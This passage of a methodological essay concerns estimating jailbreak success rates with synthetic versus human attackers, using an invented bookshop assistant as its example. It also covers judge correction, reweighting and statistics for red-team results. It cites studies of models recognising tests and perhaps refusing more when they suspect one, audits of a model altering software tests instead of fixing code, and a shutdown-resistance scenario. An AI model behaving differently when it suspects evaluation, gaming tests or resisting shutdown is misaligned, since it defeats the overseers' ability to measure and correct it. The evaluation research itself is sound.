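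Most of the ten tested models misbehaved about as often as before, although several took less initiative. The researchers read the transcripts and found that their changes were a likely reason, because they had moved the opportunities for misbehaviour to later in the conversation and surrounded them with mundane content, so some models missed them. A bookshop that made its synthetic customers more natural could make the same mistake. If a customer buries her question about the murderer in a long complaint about a late delivery, the assistant may overlook it and appear safer.

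In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real code, tool definitions and system prompts (a product's standing instructions to its model). A judge compared each audit with a real conversation and tried to pick the real one. It picked the audit 32.8% of the time, up from 4.6% (50% would be chance). The audits tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 would alter a software test instead of fixing the code. How often it did so didn't change significantly, but 50 audits per condition may be too few to detect a moderate change.

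The user's messages, which matter most for synthetic attacks, improved less. Giving the auditor many real messages from WildChat as inspiration made its own messages hardly more realistic.

Sometimes the task itself looks suspicious. In a scenario about a model resisting its own shutdown, using real code and prompts left the audits' success rate at fooling the judge near 0%. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and doing both raised it to 19.3%. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* also attributes models' recognition of tests to the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. Anthropic deliberately keeps suspicious elements when the audit is meant to test them.

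Real attacks can look like tests for the same reason. When Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare pairs of real conversations, it tended to pick harmful WildChat conversations as the tests. In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.5 and the smaller Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test in about 1% of their replies to harmful WildChat requests. A developer should therefore aim for synthetic attacks that the model takes for tests as often as it does human attacks, not as rarely as ordinary chats. In the formula, this means making *g* equal to *h*, not zero.

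### Whether recognition changes refusals

The strongest association between recognition and refusal comes from *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (Zhuang and Aranguri, 2026). Qwen3-32B answered 55 harmful prompts about 500 times each, and these were the prompts that had produced the most recognition in a safety test called FORTRESS. The model refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it thought its abilities were being tested, and 79.8% when it thought its safety was being tested.

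Other studies found little effect, though *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who found that mentioning a test had only a limited effect on the behaviour of open-weight models, whether the models brought it up themselves or the researchers inserted it into their reasoning. It also cites Aranguri and Bloom, who found that such mentions caused more refusals in Kimi K2.5 on FORTRESS. Both findings can be right if the effect depends on the model and the test. The two studies of Petri better fit the finding of little effect, since models recognised tests less often while most misbehaviour stayed about the same, but neither study measured refusals of attacks by simulated users.

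A correlation between suspicion and refusal doesn't show that suspicion causes refusal, because a blatantly harmful request may cause both. In Zhuang and Aranguri's data, the gap between responses that recognize a safety test and those that don't narrows from 45 points to 35 when every prompt gets equal weight, so part of the original gap came from which prompts raised suspicion. The model may also mention a test while justifying a refusal it would have made anyway.

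Zhuang and Aranguri tried to establish the cause by inserting sentences about being tested into the model's reasoning. The insertions changed how often the model complied, but the paper is inconsistent about which kind of sentence made it comply more.

Changing the model's internal activations doesn't easily settle the question either. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) identified neurons whose activity differed when a model's reasoning mentioned a test. They fixed 5,000 of these neurons at their average activity during reasoning that didn't mention a test. Mentions of a test almost disappeared, and QwQ-32B also refused less often.

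Suppressing recognition can reduce refusals even if recognition didn't cause them, because the same neurons contribute to both. QwQ-32B refused less even in responses that wouldn't have mentioned a test, and the mentions themselves accounted for only 4–10% of the fall in refusals. When the researchers preserved the neurons' direct contribution to refusal, about half of the lost refusals returned while mentions of a test stayed rare.

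### Comparing matched human and synthetic attacks

The bookshop can test for this bias by pairing real attacks with synthetic ones. It takes a customer's attack from its logs and has a generator pursue the same goal, with the same approach and number of messages, against the old version of the assistant that the customer attacked. The current version then writes only the last reply in each conversation. Logged attacks are better for this than attacks by hired testers, because the assistant may also recognise the testers' conversations as tests.

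The shop judges the replies without knowing which conversations are synthetic. Separately, it shows each conversation to a fresh copy of the assistant and asks whether the conversation is a test, because asking during the attack would itself suggest one. The shop also counts the times the assistant brings up being tested, unprompted, in its reasoning, and includes some ordinary chats to see how often the assistant mistakes real conversations for tests.

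For 100 pairs, the shop might get these invented results:

| What the assistant took for a test | Pairs | Only the human attack succeeds | Only the synthetic attack succeeds | Human minus synthetic ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the synthetic attack | 50 | 14 | 4 | 20 points |
| Both, neither or only the human attack | 50 | 4 | 4 | 0 points |
| All pairs | 100 | 18 | 8 | 10 points |

Pairs where both attacks succeed or both fail don't affect the difference. The overall 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 10 points, so the shop would need several hundred pairs for a firm result.

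The gap appears only where the assistant recognised only the synthetic attack as artificial, as we would expect if recognition caused it. But a clumsy attack may be both easier to recognise and less persuasive, which would produce the same table. To separate the two explanations, the shop can make two copies of each conversation that differ only in a detail irrelevant to the attack. For example, one copy could use the order number 12345 and the other a more ordinary number. If the assistant recognises the copies with 12345 more often and those copies succeed less often, clumsiness can't be the reason, because both copies are equally clumsy. The number might still affect the reply in some other way, so the shop should repeat the comparison with several unrelated details and check that success falls most for those that raise recognition most.

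## Correcting the estimate and reporting it

The bookshop can calculate corrections for the judge's mistakes and for a changed mix of attacks. Each correction works only under certain conditions and makes the estimate less precise. No formula removes the bias that arises when the assistant recognises a test, so the shop has to measure that bias with matched pairs.

### Correcting for the judge

The shop should start with the judge, because every later step uses the judge's verdicts. Solving the earlier formula for the true success rate gives

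corrected ASR = (observed ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Epidemiologists use this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges. In the earlier example, the formula corrects the human rate from 13.5% to (13.5 − 5)/(90 − 5) = 10% and the synthetic rate from 22.5% to (22.5 − 15)/(90 − 15) = 10%. If the shop had used the human FPR of 5% for both sets, it would have got about 21% for the synthetic attacks, roughly twice the true rate.

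The formula fails if the TPR equals the FPR, a case that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) excludes. A judge with equal rates flags failed attacks as often as successful ones, so its verdicts carry no information. The corrected rate also becomes less precise as the TPR and FPR get closer. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) calls the difference between them *J* and notes that the variance of the corrected rate scales with 1/*J*². Other things being equal, the margin of error is four times as wide at a *J* of 0.2 as at 0.8.

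Reusing a judge's error rates from one model to correct its results on another can make the estimate less accurate, though it saves the expense of new labels. In Wan and colleagues' test of judges, the HarmBench classifier measured a success rate of 1.9% on Llama 3, while human labels gave 5.0%. Correcting the 1.9% with the classifier's error rates on Llama 2 gives 0.9%, which is even further from the human-labeled rate.

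Fiedler found a similar failure when comparing Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. One judge had a *J* of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and a comparison that used the same error rates for both models confidently favoured the wrong one. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* separately for each model and checking whether the difference could be zero, though passing that check doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe. A developer who labels only the human or only the synthetic conversations is sharing error rates between the two sets in the same way.

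The corrected rate is also uncertain because the error rates are estimates. If the shop estimated the synthetic set's FPR of 15% from 100 failed attacks, that FPR has a margin of error of about 7 points, which alone gives the corrected rate of 10% a margin of about 8 points. The shop can narrow this margin by labelling more conversations, but not by just generating more. If the judge's errors vary by attack type, the shop should correct each type's rate before combining the rates.

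### Reweighting by attack type

The next step gives each attack type its human share instead of the generator's:

reweighted ASR = Σ *p*(*t*) *b*(*t*)

In the earlier example of a changed mix, the synthetic rate was 33.2% and the human rate 19%. If 30% of the synthetic customers claimed to have read the book, as in the human set, the synthetic rate would be 0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 8% = 20.6%.

Reweighting therefore removes 12.6 of the 14.2 points. The remaining 1.6 points come from drift within types, and this remainder is small partly because two errors happen to offset each other. Synthetic attacks succeed 10 points too often in one type, which adds 3.0 points to the overall estimate, and 2 points too rarely in the other, which subtracts 1.4.

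According to *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023), this kind of reweighting is valid only if the weights are known, each type has the same success rate in both populations, and every type in the target population occurs in the source. The drift within types shows that the example breaks the second condition, so the 20.6% estimate is better but still biased.

The weights are uncertain too. If the shop estimated the 30% share from 100 human conversations, that share has a margin of error of 9 points. Since the two types differ by 42 points in success rate, this uncertainty alone gives the reweighted rate a margin of nearly 4 points, however many synthetic conversations the shop generates.

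Weighting can't correct for an attack type that the generator never produced, because that type has no measured success rate. The shop can only calculate limits on the overall rate. Suppose the generated set covers half of the human attacks, and the covered types succeed 20% of the time. The overall rate is then between 10%, if the missing half never succeeds, and 60%, if it always does. With 95% coverage, the limits would be 19% and 24%, which is often close enough.

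This problem is milder for types that the generator rarely produced. If half of the customers ask outright but the customer does so in only 10 of 1,000 generated conversations, those 10 conversations get half the weight in the reweighted rate.

### Counting seeds as well as conversations

A margin of error calculated from the number of conversations assumes that they are independent. Conversations from the same seed share a plan, so if one succeeds, the others are more likely to. The within-seed correlation *ρ* measures this tendency. It is 0 if conversations from the same seed are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if they all succeed or fail together. With *m* conversations per seed, the design effect is

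1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

and dividing the number of conversations by it gives the effective sample size. Suppose the shop generates 4,000 conversations from 200 seeds, 20 from each, with a correlation of 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the set carries about as much information as 600 independent conversations. At a success rate of 20%, the margin of error is 3.2 points instead of 1.2.

Generating more conversations from the same seeds barely increases the effective sample. With 40 conversations per seed, the shop would have 8,000 conversations but an effective sample of only 630. The effective sample could never exceed 200/0.3, or about 667, however many conversations it generated. Collecting 200 more seeds and generating 20 conversations from each would double the effective sample to nearly 1,200.

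The shop can calculate an interval with a bootstrap that resamples whole seeds. It draws 200 seeds at random with replacement, takes all the conversations from each, recalculates the success rate, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If some customers wrote several seeds, the shop should resample customers instead of seeds. If the generator saw three seeds at a time, the shop should keep the same three together every time, or there will be no separate groups to resample.

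The same procedure can include the judge's uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an imperfect classifier to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers resampled 82 whole papers, drew new values for the classifier's error rates to reflect the limited number of labels, and applied the judge correction. When the observed rate fell below the false positive rate, the formula gave a negative result, which they set to zero. The bookshop could also redraw the human mix of attack types in each round.

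This interval still describes one generator. All 4,000 conversations share that generator's habits, and resampling seeds can't show what another generator would have written.

### Using synthetic results to sharpen a human estimate

Most developers have some human results for the current model, but adding synthetic results to them can bias the estimate. Suppose 38 of 200 human attacks succeed (19%) and 654 of 2,000 synthetic ones do (32.7%). Pooling them gives 31.5%, with a margin of error of about 2 points. That interval is narrow but very probably wrong. *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference* (2026) describes the same danger in surveys that add simulated respondents to real ones. Limiting the number of synthetic answers or giving them less weight can help, but according to the paper there has been no general way to choose a safe combination from the data.

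Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem by using the human results to measure the error in a model's predictions. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume a small sample with both true outcomes and predictions, and a large sample with predictions only. The estimate is the average prediction in the large sample, minus the average amount by which predictions exceed true outcomes in the small sample. If the predictions in the small sample are 10 points too high on average, the formula subtracts 10 points from the large-sample average.

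In one of their tests, Angelopoulos and colleagues used a computer vision model and human labels to estimate the share of galaxies with spiral arms. Showing that the share exceeded 20% took 189 human labels with the model's help and 449 without it. When they treated predictions as true outcomes, the resulting intervals missed the right answer in every application.

*AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to testing AI models and added a weight *λ*, which is 1 if the predictions count fully and 0 if the estimate ignores them. The estimate is unbiased for any weight fixed in advance, even if the predictions are biased, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) also states. With large samples, a well-chosen weight makes the estimate at least as precise as one from the human sample alone.

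One test used GPT-4o-mini to predict human choices in about 16,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. Using the predictions made each human choice 20% to 25% more informative. In a test on proteins, giving the predictions full weight did worse than ignoring them, but the tuned weight raised the effective sample size by about 50%.

In the data that Boyeau and colleagues call synthetic, people wrote the prompts and a model produced only the labels. Their result therefore supports using a model to judge a large set of human-written attacks while people check a random sample, but it doesn't directly support replacing the human attackers with a model. They also warn that the guarantees fail if the data don't represent the inputs the model will receive in use.

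Generated attackers pose a more basic problem. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) points out that synthetic samples provide no information about the real population without an assumption linking the two populations. Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, create a link by generating each synthetic text from a particular real text. They estimate one quantity for the real data and another for the synthetic data, and use the synthetic estimate only to the extent that its errors are correlated with those of the real estimate. If the errors are unrelated, the final estimate relies on the real data alone in large samples. Bashari, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *General Synthetic-Powered Inference*, offer a method with a similar fallback for statistical tests and other procedures.

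### A paired design for attacks

The bookshop can build the same kind of link into its test of assistant version 3:

1. Draw 2,000 attacks at random from the log, each by a different customer. Describe each as a scenario that states what the customer wanted and knew.
2. Choose 200 of the scenarios at random before running anything.
3. Have the generator play all 2,000 scenarios against version 3, once each, and let the automatic judge score the results.
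4. Give each of the 200 chosen scenarios to a different volunteer, who attacks version 3 under the same message limit without seeing the synthetic attempt. Have staff judge these conversations.

Suppose the 200 pairs turn out as follows.

| | Human attack succeeds | Human attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic attack succeeds | 30 | 30 |
| Synthetic attack fails | 8 | 132 |

The human rate is 19% and the synthetic rate on the same scenarios is 30%. On the other 1,800 scenarios the synthetic rate is 33%, which suggests that the 200 were slightly harder than average. The estimate adjusts for this:

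combined ASR = human ASR + *λ* × (synthetic ASR on the other scenarios − synthetic ASR on the paired ones)

The most precise weight here is about 0.4, so the combined rate is 19% + 0.4 × 3 points = 20.2%. Its margin of error is

1.96 × √(variance of (*Y* − *λf*) / 200 + *λ*² × variance of *f* / 1,800)

where *Y* and *f* are 1 if the human and synthetic attacks succeed and 0 if they fail. This comes to 4.7 points, compared with 5.4 for the human attacks alone. The synthetic conversations have done the work of about 60 extra volunteers. With a weight of 1, the margin would have been 6.2 points, and the shop would have been better off ignoring them.

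Drift, judge errors and the assistant's suspicion that it is being tested don't bias this estimate if they affect the 200 scenarios and the 1,800 alike, because they cancel in the subtraction. They do make the synthetic results worse at predicting the human ones, which limits how much the synthetic scenarios can help. If *r* is the correlation between paired outcomes, even an unlimited number of synthetic scenarios can't multiply the effective number of human attempts by more than 1/(1 − *r*²). In the example *r* is 0.52, so the limit is about 273 attempts from 200. The limit would be more than 1,000 with a correlation of 0.9, and about 220 with a correlation of 0.3.

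A developer can therefore get a better estimate by improving how well the generator predicts which human attacks succeed, or by recruiting more people. The random human sample is necessary because it ties the estimate to the target population. Even this design can still misrepresent that population, because volunteers who follow a scenario may try less hard than customers who want to know the ending, and the log sample lacks any attacks that the shop's search missed.

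### What a clean result shows about rare failures

Many of the failures that worry developers most are too rare for the paired design. If neither the volunteers nor the generator succeeded, every variance in the formula would be zero, and so would the margin of error. It would then look as if the shop had proved that its assistant never gives away an ending.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues that a safety claim needs enough trials to detect the failure in question, test inputs that represent those in real use, and results that carry over to rewordings and new kinds of attack. To work out how many trials are enough, Kaur starts from the chance that *n* independent trials produce no failure when the true failure rate is *p*, which is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench set, a model that fails 1% of the time has only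 a 0.5% chance of showing no failures, while one that fails 0.1% of the time has a 59% chance.

A test with zero failures still puts an upper limit on the failure rate. After 520 clean trials, the rate is below 0.57%, or one in 174, with 95% confidence. Kaur also asks how far a clean result should shift belief from the hypothesis that the model fails at rate *p* to the hypothesis that it fails half as often. The table gives the number of independent trials needed for such a shift.

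| What a clean result achieves | *p* = 1% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles the odds of the lower rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at rate *p* | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Multiplies the odds of the lower rate by ten | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

A developer who can run at most 100,000 trials cannot double the odds with a clean result once the failure rate is below about one in 72,000. Kaur concludes that developers in this position should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other evidence.

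Kaur also reports that at a failure rate of 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts provides 1.4 times as much evidence as a single failure. A model with that rate should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure also points towards a lower rate. When the failure rate is below about 0.13%, a single failure provides more evidence than a clean result.

These calculations require independent trials, so generating more conversations doesn't necessarily get past the limit on trials, even though writing 138,629 of them would cost less than $3,000 at one or two cents each. At a within-seed correlation of 0.3, conversations from 200 seeds are worth at most about 667 independent ones, however many are generated. That is too few to test for a failure rate of even 0.1%. Kaur warns against putting an effective sample size into the exact formula for an upper limit, which needs a whole number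 of independent trials, and recommends a model that includes the correlation. The shop can also count seeds instead of conversations. If none of 200 independent seeds led to a success, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1.5% of similar seeds would lead to one in the same number of conversations. Treating all 4,000 conversations as independent would give a limit of 0.07%, about 20 times lower.

Even if the conversations were independent, they would put an upper limit only on the success rate of the generator's attacks. Kaur points out that zero failures on one distribution put no upper limit on failures on another, unless something links the two. The model might be weak against a kind of attack that people use all the time but the test almost never includes.

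A better attacker can sometimes provide evidence that adding more prompts cannot. Suppose an adaptive attack gets a failure from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. By Kaur's calculation, one clean run carries as much evidence as about 4,400 fixed prompts would for a failure rate of 0.1%. If the attack succeeded on 90% of both kinds, a clean run would not help distinguish them, so a high attack success rate alone doesn't make a test informative. To learn how often the attack succeeds on unsafe models, the developer has to try it on a model known to have the weakness. The bookshop could run its generator against a version of its assistant that it has deliberately made careless. A whole adaptive run counts as one trial, however many messages it contains.

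Kaur's audit estimated that eight existing test sets, with 250 to 2,100 prompts each, had a 15% to 59% chance of detecting that a model's failure rate had fallen from 1% to 0.5%. An 80% chance would require about 3,700 prompts per model. These percentages are only a rough guide because the failure rates are assumptions and one of the eight sets measures unnecessary refusals.

Kaur's review of published results doesn't depend on these assumptions. In nine documents from AI developers, Kaur found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials, and none that reported how far the trials depended on one another. The result with exact counts, from the Claude 2 model card, was four harmful cases in 328 prompts, which gives an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% per prompt. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful,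 so readers can't calculate the rate per response.

### When to withhold a combined rate

The shop should publish its human and synthetic rates side by side, without combining them, in any of these cases:

- The human attacks aren't a random sample from the target population, or the shop chose them after seeing the synthetic results.
- The human sample contains fewer than about ten successes or ten failures, which makes the margin of error unreliable. If it contains no successes, the shop should report the upper limit from the human sample alone.
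- The shop dropped scenarios because the synthetic attack failed. Rerunning the ones it kept does not repair this.
- The human and synthetic attacks faced different versions of the assistant, message limits or rules for success.
- The combined interval is wider than the human one.

A reweighted synthetic rate needs further checks because there are no human results on the current model to compare it with. The shop should withhold the rate if more than about 5% of human attacks belong to types missing from the synthetic set, if nobody has measured the judge's errors on synthetic conversations, or if the judge's true positive rate exceeds its false positive rate by less than about 50 percentage points. These cutoffs are judgment calls. Fiedler recommends more caution as the difference between the judge's two rates shrinks, but sets no fixed limit.

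### A completed report

The table below reports the paired test, with invented details and 95% intervals in brackets. It includes many of the items Kaur asks for. After both corrections, the 2,000 synthetic conversations give as wide an interval as the 200 human ones, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the judge's error rates.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target population | Customers who try to learn an ending through the shop's English website chat, November 2026 to April 2027 |
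| Rule for success | Any reply gives away the murderer within ten customer messages |
| Tested model | Assistant version 3, 12–16 October 2026 |
| Trials | One conversation per scenario, each from a different customer, so the design effect is 1 |
| Human-only ASR | 38 of 200, 19.0% (13.6–24.4%) |
| Synthetic-only ASR | 654 of 2,000, 32.7% (30.6–34.8%) |
| Synthetic ASR after judge correction | 23.6% (18.3–28.9%) |
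| Synthetic ASR after judge correction and reweighting | 21.0% (15.6–26.4%) |
| Combined ASR | 20.2% (15.5–24.9%), with a weight of 0.4 and a correlation of 0.52 |
| Drift in approach | 30% of human and 45% of synthetic customers claim to have read the book, a distance of 0.15; two random groups of 100 people differ by about 0.05 |
| Coverage | Both attack types present (claims to have read the book; other approaches) |
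| Classifier test | 71% accuracy in telling human from synthetic conversations |
| Taken for a test when asked | 8% of human and 31% of synthetic conversations |
| Acceptance rate | 2,000 of 2,340 conversations (85%); 210 refusals and 130 that lost the goal, each replaced by a new attempt at the same scenario; none dropped because the attack failed |
| Generator | Model G, version of 1 September 2026, instructions version 4 |
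| Judges | Two staff members for human attacks; Model H, version of 15 August 2026, for synthetic ones |
| Model H's errors on synthetic attacks | Caught 90 of 100 successes; wrongly flagged 45 of 300 failures |
| Combined rate published? | Yes; none of the reasons for withholding it applies |
| Known gaps | Attacks that the log search missed; volunteers' motivation; changes in customers' behaviour after the test |
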